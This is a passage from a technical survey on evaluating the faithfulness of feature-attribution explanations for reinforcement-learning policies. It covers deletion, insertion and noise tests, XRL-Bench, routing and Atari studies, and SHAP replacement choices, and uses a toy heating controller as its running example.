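Deletion and insertion also measure different things. Restoring $e$ alone raises the margin from 0 to 2, so the cold room is sufficient for heating, but it isn't necessary, because removing $e$ alone changes nothing. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* constructs a four-feature model in which this kind of conflict reverses the rankings of explanations. The model's score is 20, and removing the features one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. An explanation with those four scores predicts the effect of removing any one feature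 exactly. But it ranks last of three explanations on two other tests. Removing its top two features together lowers the score the least (by 14, against 15 and 19), and keeping only its top two lowers the score the most (by 19, against 13 and 14). The other two explanations swap places between those tests.

### Counting changed actions and adding noise

For a controller with discrete actions, the simplest output to record is the action itself. The flip rate at $k$ is the share of test states in which replacing the top $k$ inputs changes the action:

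$$\text{flip@}k = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\mathbb{1}\bigl[\pi(s^{(k)}) \neq \pi(s)\bigr]$$

Counting flips is easy to interpret but crude. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), which uses flips to test explanations of language models, notes that they show whether a boundary was crossed but not how large the change was. Removing the price from the heating controller's input doubles the margin from 1 to 2, but this counts as no effect because the action doesn't flip.

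XRL-Bench, a benchmark by Xiong and colleagues, includes two measures based on the same idea. AIM (accuracy on important features masked) is how often the action stays the same when the top $k$ features are set to zero, so at each $k$ it equals one minus the flip rate, and a lower score is better. AUM (accuracy on unimportant features masked) does the same with the bottom $k$ features, and a higher score is better. AIM is a deletion test with actions as the output. AUM is the corresponding insertion test, because masking the bottom features leaves only the top ones.

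Suppose the ranking is $e$, $d$, $p$. The heating controller still heats after losing $e$, but not after losing $e$ and $d$ or all three inputs, so its average AIM over the three values of $k$ is 1/3. It still heats after losing $p$, and after losing both $p$ and $d$, so AUM is 2/3. A random ranking averages 5/9 on both.

The other two measures, PGI and PGU, shake the features instead of removing them. They come from *OpenXAI* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of classifiers. PGI (prediction gap on important feature perturbation) adds a little Gaussian noise to the top $k$ features, holds the rest constant, and averages the absolute change in the output:

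$$\text{PGI} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|f(s) - f(s')\bigr|$$

where $s'$ is the noisy state. PGU adds the noise to the unimportant features instead. A good explanation should have a high PGI and a low PGU.

Suppose the noise added to each of the heating controller's inputs has a standard deviation of 0.1. Noise that lowers $e$ has no effect, because the forecast keeps the margin from falling, while noise that raises $e$ raises the margin by twice as much. The average change is 0.08. Noise in the price moves the margin in both directions by its own size, which also averages 0.08. Noise in the forecast changes the margin by an average of 0.16, because the controller doubles the forecast before comparing it with the room. This test therefore gives the same score to the cold room, which is enough to turn the heating on, and the high price, which counts against turning it on. It also ranks the forecast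 above the room, although deletion gives them the same score.

If the output is the action instead of the margin, the test detects almost nothing, because the price would have to rise by 1 (ten standard deviations) before the heating went off. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shows the same problem with a classifier that looks only at whether its first feature is positive. At a point where that feature is 2, PGI is zero for every explanation until the noise is wide enough to cross the boundary, and by then many of the noisy points are unlike any real data.

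### The four measures in XRL-Bench

In 2024, Xiong and colleagues computed all four measures for policies in six games. In four of the games, the state is a table of numbers: Cart Pole (4 features), Lunar Lander (8), Flappy Bird (12) and Dunk City Dynasty, a commercial basketball game with 520 features and 52 actions. In the other two, Breakout and Pong, the state consists of screen images.

They compared seven explanation methods on the tabular games. TabularSHAP is their own, and computes Shapley values on a tree surrogate. DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP and integrated gradients work from the policy network's gradients. The rest are SARFA, a version of LIME for tables, and the perturbation method of Greydanus and colleagues. The image games used five of the seven, without TabularSHAP and TabularLIME. All scores are averages over $k$, the number of altered features. These are the results for Cart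 Pole, in which the policy balances a pole on a cart:

| Method | AIM (lower is better) | AUM (higher is better) | PGI (higher is better) | PGU (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.260 | 0.837 | 0.654 | 0.311 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.268 | 0.827 | 0.655 | 0.312 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.377 | 0.740 | 0.651 | 0.324 |
| Perturbation | 0.556 | 0.574 | 0.411 | 0.569 |
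| SARFA | 0.602 | 0.558 | 0.503 | 0.569 |
| TabularLIME | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 |

TabularSHAP is clearly the best method on AIM and AUM, but its ranking is worse than random by the noise measures, PGI and PGU. Noise on the features it ranks as unimportant moves the output more (0.522) than noise on those it ranks as important (0.452). TabularLIME has the worst AIM of the seven methods but nearly the best noise scores. Across the methods, the rank correlation is 0.96 between AIM and AUM and 0.90 between PGI and PGU, but only 0.21 between AIM and PGI.

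The conflict is milder in Lunar Lander. TabularLIME is best on both noise measures but fifth of seven on both masking measures, while TabularSHAP is best on masking and fifth on noise.

Xiong and colleagues attribute TabularSHAP's scores on the noise tests to the tests, which they consider imprecise and lacking in theory. They may be partly right, but this conclusion also favors the method they developed. A simpler explanation is that adding small noise measures how steeply the output changes near the current state, while masking moves a feature to zero. The same feature can therefore have a large effect in one test and almost none in the other.

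Rawal and colleagues argue that LIME and PGI both rely on the model's responses to random variations of the input, and that both reduce to the gradient as the noise shrinks. PGI and PGU should therefore give better scores to LIME and gradient methods, whatever the policy does. The XRL-Bench results fit this argument well. TabularLIME or a gradient method scores best in seven of the eight noise comparisons on tabular games, and TabularSHAP scores best in the eighth, PGU in Flappy Bird.

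Rawal and colleagues also tested whether this bias matters in practice. They used ten classifiers that relied on a protected attribute, such as race, but that an attacker had modified so that LIME or SHAP would attribute their outputs to a harmless feature. PGI failed to score the true explanation above the false one in 3 of the 10 cases, and PGU failed in 7. Their own measure, AXE, succeeded in all ten. AXE checks whether an explanation's top features are enough to predict the model's output from similar cases in the real data, without altering any inputs. But a feature that merely accompanies the real cause can predict the output just as well. If a room is cold exactly when the forecast is cold, AXE can't be used to determine which of the two a controller is using.

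The way XRL-Bench ranks features makes its results harder to interpret. Some methods give negative scores, and it isn't obvious whether a large negative score means a feature is important. Xiong and colleagues therefore ranked the features twice, once by signed score and once by absolute size, and reported whichever result was better. So a method's AIM and PGI may come from different rankings. SARFA and the perturbation method give only positive scores, so they had only one ranking to report.

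Keeping the better of two attempts improves the expected score even when the rankings are random. On the heating controller, a single random ranking has an expected AIM of 0.56 (lower is better), while the better of two independent random rankings averages 0.48. The benchmark's results don't include a random ranking, so it is hard to know which scores beat chance.

Some of the methods probably don't identify the features that matter to the policy. In Flappy Bird, masking the "important" features left the action unchanged more often than masking the "unimportant" ones for every method except TabularSHAP. In Pong, AUM ranged from 0.148 to 0.169 across the five methods, so with the "unimportant" pixels masked, the policy chose its original action about as often as a random choice among the game's six actions would (16.7% of the time). DeepSHAP had the best AIM in Pong, but with AUM this low,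 that is weak evidence that its maps identify the pixels that matter. The evidence from Breakout is stronger, because DeepSHAP again had the best AIM and its AUM was 0.630, compared with 0.25 for a random choice among that game's four actions.

### A test on vehicle-routing policies

*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) applied a wider set of tests to policies that plan delivery routes. These policies build a route by repeatedly choosing the next customer, subject to constraints such as vehicle capacity, delivery time windows and total distance. Afifi tested six versions with 50 customers each, combining three encoders (the part of the network that represents the problem) with two decoders (the part that chooses the next customer). One encoder uses attention, another uses a graph of the customers, and the third adds a mixture-of-experts layer to the graph encoder. The "hard-mask" decoder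 can choose only customers that satisfy every constraint. The "recourse" decoder can also choose customers that break a constraint, but it was penalized for doing so during training.

These policies are competent. On average, the hard-mask versions came within 1.4% to 1.8% of the best known route costs, and the recourse versions came within about 3%. In separate tests of the encoders, both graph versions represented the active constraints more clearly than the attention version.

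Afifi scored the explanations on five criteria:

- Fidelity is the flip rate after removing the top customers, along with the drop in the log-probability of the original choice.
- Concentration is how much of the total score falls on a few features.
- Stability is whether retrained copies of the policy yield the same explanation. This differs from the meaning of stability elsewhere in this field, which concerns small changes to the input.
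- Sanity compares the flip rate with that of a copy whose weights are random.
- Actionability is whether a small change to the problem leads to a different choice.

Removing the single top-ranked customer changed the decision in 46% to 52% of steps, depending on the version. Removing the top five raised this only to between 47% and 56%. Afifi doesn't report how often removing a random customer changes the decision, which is an important comparison. The results also don't separate out the steps where the policy had chosen the top-ranked customer, in which a change would be unsurprising.

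In all six versions, removing three customers unexpectedly lowered the log-probability of the original choice by less than removing one did. For the attention encoder with the hard mask, the drop was 6.37 after one removal and 4.56 after three. The most likely reason is that Afifi ranks customers by the absolute size of their scores, so the second and third may compete with the chosen customer, and removing a competitor makes the original choice more probable. Similarly, in the heating controller, removing the price after the other two inputs raises the margin from −1 to 0.

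Afifi used three attribution methods: gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes contributions backwards through the network. Their flip rates for the top customer, averaged over the six versions, were within 2 percentage points of each other, but they attributed the choice to different constraints. For the attention encoder, gradients put about 60% of the weight on capacity and demand, integrated gradients put the largest share, over 40%, on time windows, and DeepLIFT shifted much of the weight to the decoder's running state.

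The deletion test removes whole customers, so a customer's demand, location and time window all disappear together. It therefore cannot show whether capacity or time windows drive a choice, and the evidence supports a weaker claim than Afifi's conclusion that equally faithful explanations can give different accounts of the same decision. Separating the two would require a test that neutralises one kind of constraint across all customers and leaves the others in place.

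The comparison with random weights gave clearer results:

| Encoder | Flip rate, trained | Flip rate, random weights | Log-probability drop, trained | Log-probability drop, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.47 | 0.27 | 6.18 | 0.01 |
| Graph | 0.49 | 0.12 | 7.65 | −0.32 |
| Graph with experts | 0.47 | 0.14 | 7.28 | −0.40 |

All three encoders pass, though the attention encoder's trained flip rate is only about 1.7 times the random one, compared with roughly 4 times for the graph encoders. Afifi infers that part of the attention encoder's attribution comes from its architecture rather than from training. Another possibility is that a random network may give customers nearly equal probabilities, so a tiny change could flip its choice. The log-probability drop of only 0.01 supports this explanation. The flip ratio would then depend partly on how close those probabilities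 happened to be in each random network.

Across four copies of each policy version, trained from different random seeds, the explanations ranked the same customer first only about half the time. The dominant kind of constraint was more consistent, matching in 95% to 99% of comparisons for the attention encoder and 81% to 89% for the graph encoders with the hard mask, but in only about 63% for the graph encoders with recourse. Disagreement isn't necessarily a fault in the explanations, since separately trained networks may actually make decisions in different ways.

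The search for counterfactual states uses the gradient to estimate how much each of seven quantities, such as a customer's demand or the vehicle's capacity, would have to change to close the gap between the policy's choice and the next-best one. It then tests the three smallest changes on the policy itself. At least one of them switched the policy's choice at 32% to 49% of steps. This is a lower bound, because a longer search could find such changes at more steps.

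Some of these changes work by making a forbidden customer feasible. Such changes appeared at 3% to 6% of steps with the recourse decoders and never with the hard-mask decoders. This could be because the hard mask hides forbidden customers from the search, so Afifi reran the search with those customers included and still found none. Afifi concludes that the difference comes from how the policies were trained, because a hard-mask policy never learns to give forbidden customers a meaningful score.

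### When two inputs can each do the job

Removing the top customer left about half of the routing decisions unchanged. The explanation may still be correct in these cases, as the heating controller shows. Removing any one of its inputs leaves the margin at 1 or more, so the heating stays on and every possible explanation, including a correct one, scores 0 on flip@1. The inputs $e$ and $d$ are redundant because each is enough to keep the heating on when the other is removed.

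Removing both takes the margin to −1 and turns the heating off. At $k = 2$, the Shapley ranking flips the action, while a random ranking does so only a third of the time, because only one of the three possible pairs flips it. An easy precaution is to keep removing features in order of rank until the action changes, and to report how many removals that took. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* mentions a measure of this kind, the minimal deletion set. For the heating controller, the number of removals is 2 for the Shapley ranking and 3 for a ranking with the price first.

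In the routing study, removing five customers instead of one raised the flip rate by at most 5 percentage points. So redundancy among the top five customers can explain only a few of the decisions that stayed the same when one was removed. The rest may depend on lower-ranked customers, or the policy may have had no other feasible choice, which was the case at 14% to 26% of steps.

Researchers still remove features one at a time, even where some features seem likely to be redundant. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) measures the importance of a patient feature by cutting its connections to the policy network, which is equivalent to setting the feature to zero, and computing the change in the probability of survival. If two features carried much the same information, cutting either one alone might barely change that probability, so both would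 look unimportant.

In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) found evidence of this problem in a robot policy that receives two camera views, the robot's joint readings and a written instruction. They divided each of 30 simulated tasks into three to six phases and treated each input in each phase as one block. They ranked the blocks in several ways, replaced the top one to five blocks with average values, and reran the whole task each time. The deletion score below measures how much success is lost, and the insertion score measures how much is regained, so higher is better for both.

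| Ranking of blocks | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Removing one block at a time | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Immediate change in the action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random | 0.278 | 0.005 |

One-at-a-time removal did about as well as Shapley values on deletion (the difference is within the margin of error) but much worse on insertion. Redundancy would produce this pattern, because removing blocks one at a time finds those the robot can't do without but misses blocks that can substitute for each other, some of which the robot also needs to complete the task. Other results in the study also suggest redundancy. In about 31% of the pairs of blocks from different phases, the two blocks together contributed less than the sum of their separate effects. When Kim and Park removed the earlier block of such a pair, the later block's contribution to the success rate rose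 from 2.5 to 8.2 percentage points.

Rerunning the task also shows whether the robot can recover from a missing input, which a test on recorded states can't. But task success is a coarse measure, because a removal can change the robot's behaviour considerably and still count as harmless. Among the redundant pairs, later inputs often allowed the robot to complete the task without bringing the arm back to its original path.

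### Removing inputs in groups

The natural way to handle redundant features is to remove and score them in groups. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) proves that if features act jointly, no set of per-feature scores can add up to the right change for every subset inserted or deleted, whereas scores for suitable groups can match all of these changes exactly.

The heating controller needs four groups. Let $z$ be 1 for an input that is present and 0 for one that the tester has replaced. At the example state, the margin is

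$$m = 2z_e + 2z_d - 2z_e z_d - z_p$$

The room alone scores 2, the forecast alone scores 2, the price scores −1, and the room and forecast as a pair score −2. The pair's score is negative because the two inputs are redundant, so having both adds 2 less to the margin than the sum of their separate effects. This formula gives the right margin for all eight combinations, while the best linear fit in the first section was off by 0.5 for each.

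You et al. also calculate that, in their examples, the smallest possible error of per-feature scores grows exponentially with the number of features. Some of that growth is automatic, because they sum the error over all subsets of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each new feature.

Because of the same doubling, testing groups of features can take far more removals than testing single features. Removing Dunk City Dynasty's 520 features one at a time takes 520 removals per state, but removing every pair takes 134,940, and removing every subset is infeasible. *BXRL* (2026) puts the practical limit for exact Shapley values of an agent's performance at about 20 features. Sampling greatly reduces the number of runs. Kim and Park tried 128 random orders of adding the blocks, which takes 2,688 runs of the robot for a task with 20 blocks, instead of 1,048,576. In a small artificial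 game where they could calculate the exact values, 128 orders gave an average error below 0.03.

Another approach is to find a set of features that guarantees the action, instead of scoring each feature. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) defines a minimal explanation as a set of features that fixes the decision whatever values the other features take, and that no longer does so if any feature is removed from it. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes the usual search, which starts with all the features and tries removing them one by one, keeping a feature only if the guarantee fails without it. Each step needs a proof about the network, which is much slower than an ordinary query.

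Suppose each of the heating controller's inputs can take any value between zero and its current one. The search can remove the price, then the room, and end with the forecast as the whole explanation, but if it tries the forecast before the room, it ends with the room. Both explanations are correct, but finding one doesn't show that the other exists. The search for the smallest groups of inputs whose alteration can change the decision shows both, because it returns the room and the forecast as a pair. *Towards Formal XAI* (2022) uses such pairs to save time, since every minimal explanation must include at least one input from each pair.

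Choosing the groups in advance takes the least computation. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) takes them from expert knowledge or from clusters of features that vary together in the data. This works well for duplicated sensors, but inputs can be redundant in the policy without being correlated in the data. The room's temperature and the forecast could be uncorrelated over a winter and still be redundant in the controller because of the "max" in its formula. A tester who grouped only correlated inputs would still remove these two separately, and the heating would stay on both times.

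## What replaces a removed input, and which output is measured

The removal tests on the heating controller replaced removed inputs with zero and recorded the margin. Removing an input means overwriting it with another number, and the result depends on that number and on whether the tester records the margin, the action, its Q-value, its advantage or the return of the whole episode.

### What to put in the input's place

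Zero is a suitable replacement value for the heating controller as it stands. Suppose instead that the controller received the room temperature in degrees Celsius and subtracted it from a target of 20 to get $e$. At the example state ($e = 1$, $d = 0.5$, $p = 1$), the room is at 19 degrees. If a tester replaces the 19 with 0, $e$ becomes 20 and the margin rises from 1 to 2 × 20 − 1 = 39. Removing the reading that the room is cold now seems to strengthen the case for heating, although the controller follows the same rule.

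Replacing removed inputs with their averages is less absurd than replacing them with zeros, but it changes what the scores explain. Suppose the room is on target on average over the winter and the forecast fall averages 0.5. The price input is already measured from its average, so its replacement is still zero. The Shapley values are then 0 for the room, 0 for the forecast and −1 for the price, instead of the 1, 1 and −1 obtained with zeros. They now add up to the difference between the margin of 1 and the margin of 2 at the average state, rather than the difference between 1 and 0. The average forecast is enough to turn the heating on, so only the price makes a difference.

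On game screens, testers usually overwrite pixels with black, grey, a blur or random noise. Black is close to the background colour in most Atari games, so a black patch works much like deleting the object under it. A blur keeps the rough brightness of an area but removes the detail. Noise removes both and adds a pattern that doesn't occur in any game. For tables of numbers, testers usually sample replacement values from past data. Each sampled value is realistic on its own, but its combination with the remaining inputs may not be.

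### States the policy has never met

If the room is cold exactly when the forecast is cold, replacing only the forecast can produce a cold room with a mild forecast. The controller was never trained on such a state, so its output there may be arbitrary. *ReShap* warns that simple masking can make attributions unreliable for this reason.

Sampling can avoid impossible states, at a price. Let $S$ be a random state from the policy's experience, $C$ the set of known features and $\bar C$ the rest. Marginal replacement draws the unknown features without regard to the known ones, while conditional replacement draws only from past states that match the known features:

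$$v_{\text{marg}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(s_C, S_{\bar C})\bigr] \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(S) \mid S_C = s_C\bigr]$$

Suppose only two states occur, equally often. In one, the room and the forecast are both cold ($e = 1$, $d = 0.5$), and in the other both are mild ($e = 0$, $d = 0$). The price is 1 in both states. The table gives the Shapley values in the cold state for the original controller and for the copy that ignores the forecast and heats when $2e - p$ is positive.

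| Controller | Replacement | Room | Forecast | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Conditional | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ignores the forecast | Conditional | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Original | Marginal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ignores the forecast | Marginal | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Conditional replacement credits the forecast with half the decision even in a controller that never uses it, because the room temperature can be inferred from the forecast. It evaluates the policy only in states that the policy visits, so any two policies with the same outputs in those states get the same scores. Marginal replacement can distinguish the two controllers, but only by querying them in states that never occur in the house.

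Beechey and colleagues mainly use conditional replacement. They argue that nobody can interpret a policy's response to an undefined state. They acknowledge that marginal replacement always gives an unused feature a score of zero, but think this matters little in practice because neural networks tend to use every input to some degree.

In their example, a vehicle follows the direction on each road sign and doesn't use the distance, yet conditional replacement gives direction and distance equal credit for its turns. Equal credit is wrong as an account of what the policy computes, though it is reasonable as a measure of which features carry the information needed to predict the turn.

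*SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers both kinds of replacement. Another option is to reserve a special value for "missing". Beechey and colleagues reject this for existing policies, because a policy trained without that value has not learned what it means.

### Which output to record

The action is the most direct output to record, but averaging it can mislead if the actions are only labels. If a program numbers "left" as 0, "straight on" as 1 and "right" as 2, a Shapley calculation that averages these numbers would turn an even mixture of left and right into "straight on". *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* therefore rules out averaging discrete actions and uses the probability of each action instead.

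Value-based agents such as DQN have no action probabilities, only Q-values, which combine the value of the state with the advantage of the action. If removing an input lowers the Q-value of every action by 5, the agent's choice stays the same, but a test based on Q-values would record a large effect. The score display in an Atari game, for example, indicates how well the game is going, so it can affect every Q-value without favouring any action. Huber and colleagues noticed that most saliency methods regularly highlighted the display, while none of the SARFA maps they looked at did. SARFA turns the Q-values into relative preferences, so a change common to all actions cancels out.

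To separate the two parts, Huber and colleagues measure the advantage against the average action:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a'} Q(s,a')$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. They need this version because the advantage as defined earlier is always zero for the chosen action of an agent that picks the highest Q-value. In the house from the first section, heating was worth −1 and staying off −1.71, so the average is −1.355 and heating's advantage is 0.355.

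With three or more actions, this advantage can rise even when the agent switches to a different action. Suppose an agent's Q-values are 5, 4 and 0, so it picks the first action, which has an advantage of 5 − 3 = 2. Removing an input changes the Q-values to 5, 6 and −5. The average falls to 2, so the first action's advantage rises to 3, but the agent now picks the second action. The action margin reflects this switch by falling from 1 to −1.

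### The insertion experiment on Atari agents

Huber and colleagues tested how much both choices matter in a comparison released in 2021 and published in a journal in 2022. They trained DQN agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders, and took 1,000 states from each game. The insertion test started from a fully overwritten screen and restored 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the screen, in the order given by each saliency map. They left out the deletion test because it is too similar to the way these maps are made.

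The study compared five approaches: occlusion, RISE, SARFA, LIME and the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. Occlusion covers small square patches and records the fall in the chosen action's Q-value. RISE covers random parts of the screen and averages the results. LIME came in three versions, which divide the screen into regions differently. The tests overwrote the screens with either black or random noise and recorded either the Q-value or the advantage. Random maps served as the control.

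These are the average areas under the insertion curves for Pac-Man, where higher is better. The last two methods are variants that Huber and colleagues added after seeing the first results.

| Method | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| SARFA with black | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
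| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| LIME, three versions | 2.47 to 2.83 | 0.64 to 0.94 | 0.46 to 0.67 | −0.44 to −0.36 |
| Random control | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |
| Occlusion with grey | 0.32 | −0.13 | 2.98 | 0.44 |
| SARFA with blur | 0.62 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.12 |

When the test replaces pixels with black and measures the Q-value, occlusion with a black patch scores almost six times as high as the random control. When the test uses noise instead, the same maps score below the control. Switching to a grey patch lowers the score from 3.08 to 0.32 in the black test and raises it from 0.54 to 2.98 in the noise test, probably because uniform noise averages out to mid-grey, so grey patches resemble the noisy test screens more than black ones do. Each method scores well when the test replaces pixels in much the same way as the method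 did.

The choice of output matters in the same way. In Pac-Man, occlusion, which uses the raw Q-value, scores best when the test also uses it, while SARFA scores best when the test measures the advantage with black as the replacement. Frostbite shows the same pattern, and SARFA again leads on the advantage in Space Invaders. The main exception is Breakout, where the best version of LIME scored 7.48 on the Q-value with black, against 2.13 for the control, though LIME's score had a standard deviation of 9.6.

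Huber and colleagues divide each Q-value by that of the complete screen, so every curve ends at 1. An area as high as 3.08 therefore means that the partly restored screens had, on average, about three times the Q-value of the complete screen. Occlusion found pixels that give a mostly black screen a very high Q-value, which shows less about whether the same pixels matter in a real game. The division also inflates the scores of states whose original Q-value was small.

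Some of the gaps may be due to chance, because the states came from continuous play and are not independent. If the 1,000 states carry as much information as 53 independent ones, as in the earlier example, and the two scores vary independently, occlusion's lead over the control when black replaces the removed input (2.55) is between five and six standard errors. Its shortfall when noise is used instead (0.31) is only about one standard error, which is too small to conclude that occlusion is worse than random, though its advantage does disappear.

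Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of settings across the methods. They chose among those that took up to about three seconds per map, using ten states and averaging the results over both replacements and both outputs. Even with this tuning, no method did well on all the variants. RISE came closest, but it scored far below occlusion and SARFA when those two had settings suited to the test. When noise replaced the removed input and the advantage was measured, the random maps beat every method in the original comparison in Frostbite and Space Invaders, though by very small margins.

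They recommend SARFA for explaining the choice of action, and occlusion or RISE for explaining how highly the agent rates the state. The SARFA recommendation is reasonable, but part of the evidence for it is circular because SARFA and the advantage test ignore the same thing. They leave the choice of replacement value to researchers, who must decide which kind of change is meaningful in their application.

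### How much past data SHAP needs

Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues studied the same two choices for continuous control in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Their policies controlled a lunar lander and five simulated robots, with 8 to 27 input features and 2 to 8 continuous actions at each step. They used KernelSHAP, which approximates SHAP values by sampling subsets of features, filling in the absent ones from a set of past states called background data, and fitting a weighted linear model to the policy's outputs. The slopes of that model are the approximate SHAP values.

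Engelhardt and colleagues took their background data, up to 10,000 states, from ten episodes of each policy's own behaviour. They reduced these to between 1 and 100 states, either by random sampling or by clustering similar states and keeping each cluster's centre. They then compared the resulting SHAP values with those from 1,000 background states.

With random sampling, the error fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of background states, the usual rate for averages of independent samples. Clustering gave smaller errors. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the fitted curves give an error of about 0.11 standard deviations of the action with 20 sampled states and about 0.05 with 20 cluster centres. Five background states were enough in all six tasks by the paper's criterion, which is that the error be well below the normal spread of the SHAP values. This is useful because the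 SHAP calculation can take hours, while clustering takes seconds or minutes.

The result shows that a small background set gives nearly the same answer as a large one. Both answers could still be wrong, since the 1,000-state reference fills in missing features the same way and can create the same impossible states.

Engelhardt and colleagues also warn that when the measured output is the action, a jump in an input's SHAP value can be misread as a change in that input's importance. SHAP values add up to the difference between the current action and the average action, so they jump whenever the action does. For Swimmer, a snake-like robot with two motors, the SHAP value of one velocity swings from strongly positive to strongly negative within a few steps because a motor has reversed, not because the velocity has become more or less important.

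### Hiding a feature for whole episodes

The second experiment compared SHAP values with the return. To get one importance figure per feature, Engelhardt and colleagues averaged the absolute SHAP values over 1,000 states, divided by the spread of each action, and averaged over the actions:

$$FI_j = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{i=1}^{A}\frac{1}{\sigma(a_i)}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\phi_{j,a_i}^{(n)}\bigr|$$

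where $A$ is the number of action dimensions, $N$ the number of states and $\sigma(a_i)$ the standard deviation of action $i$. They then fixed one feature at its average value, ran the policy for 100 episodes, and repeated this for every feature. If important features cost more return when hidden, the correlation between importance and the remaining return should be strongly negative.

| Task | Features | Return with all features | Correlation |
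|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | 354 | −0.909 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 279 | −0.829 |
| Walker (two legs) | 17 | 4,470 | −0.687 |
| Ant (four legs) | 27 | 5,967 | −0.557 |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | 12,098 | −0.530 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3,660 | −0.036 |

Five of the six tasks have a clear correlation, but the samples are small because each feature supplies only one data point. By a standard calculation, the 95% interval runs from about −0.98 to −0.57 for Swimmer and from −0.62 to 0.58 for Hopper, so Hopper's true correlation could be moderate.

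The simpler reason for Hopper's result, though, is that hiding any one of its 11 features caused almost the same drastic loss of return, so there was hardly any variation for the importance figures to predict. In the other tasks, too, some features with low importance were crucial. Videos of those episodes showed the robot falling over or reaching a state in which the simulator ends the episode.

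Averaging importance over states can hide features that matter only in rare states. Suppose a feature shifts the action by one standard deviation in the 1% of states where the robot is about to fall, and has no effect elsewhere. Its average importance is only 0.01, but without it the robot falls. Engelhardt and colleagues suspect that SHAP also handles interactions between features badly. They found that hiding several features together often ruined performance even when hiding each one alone did little harm, which is a sign of redundancy.

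An average return can hide just as much. When the Swimmer policy loses the angle of the robot's front tip as an input, episodes go either very well or very badly, so their mean return describes almost none of them. The policy still receives the tip's angular velocity, but this is zero at both ends of the swing, so the policy can't tell which side the tip is on. The robot keeps swimming if the policy happens to move the rear motor the right way, and otherwise it stops completely.

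### Retraining without the feature

Fixing a feature at its average for a whole episode keeps the policy in unfamiliar states, so a collapse could come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. One remedy is to train a new policy that never has the feature. Engelhardt and colleagues did this for Hopper, training one new policy for each hidden feature.

The retrained policies did much better than the original policy with the same feature hidden. Eight of the 11 reached a return of about 3,000 or more, though none matched the original's 3,660. The other three lacked the torso angle, the thigh angle or the foot's angular velocity. Most of Hopper's features are therefore not essential to the task, and the original policy collapsed largely because of its own reliance on them. With only one new policy per feature, differences of a few hundred points could come from luck in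 training.

Retraining can't show what the original policy relied on. The copy of the heating controller that ignores the forecast turns the heating off at the example state when its room input is set to zero, so it depends completely on that input. In a house where the forecast is cold exactly when the room is, a new controller trained without the room input could learn to use the forecast and do just as well. That result would show that the task doesn't require the room input, even though the original controller depends on it.

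In Hopper, the correlation between the original policy's importance figures and the retrained policies' returns was 0.205. Engelhardt and colleagues say there was no reason to expect a relationship, so this result is not evidence for or against SHAP.

Beechey and colleagues add two objections to retraining as a way to represent missing features. Training may fail when the remaining features don't identify the state. And if the original policy was flawed or didn't learn from rewards, a new policy trained for reward may behave quite differently from how the original would with less information. Computing exact Shapley values would also require training a policy for every subset of features, which means 2,048 policies for Hopper.

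### Explaining behaviour, predicted value and return

Beechey and colleagues deal with the choice of output by defining a separate Shapley calculation for each one. They call the framework SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning). For behaviour, the output is the probability of an action when the agent knows only the features in $C$:

$$\tilde\pi_s^a(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(s', a)$$

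where $p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)$ is how often the policy is in state $s'$ among the states that match the known features. This is conditional replacement, and it gives the closest possible approximation to the policy, in mean squared error, that uses only those features. For predictions, an estimate of the state's value takes the place of $\pi(s', a)$ in the same formula.

The calculation for return differs because missing information can change what the agent does next. The agent uses the probabilities $\tilde\pi_s^a(C)$ whenever it is in the state under study and its normal policy everywhere else, and the output is the return it collects. *BXRL* also describes a global form, from an early version of the framework, in which the agent lacks the features in every state.

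The road-sign example gives a different result for each output. The vehicle loses 1 point per move and gains 10 for reaching its destination. The first sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the second points left and gives 2 miles.

| Sign | Output | Direction | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 10 miles | Probability of turning right | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Right, 10 miles | Predicted return | −0.25 | −0.25 |
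| Right, 10 miles | Return | 0 | 0 |
| Left, 2 miles | Probability of turning left | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Left, 2 miles | Predicted return | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Left, 2 miles | Return | 2.5 | 2.5 |

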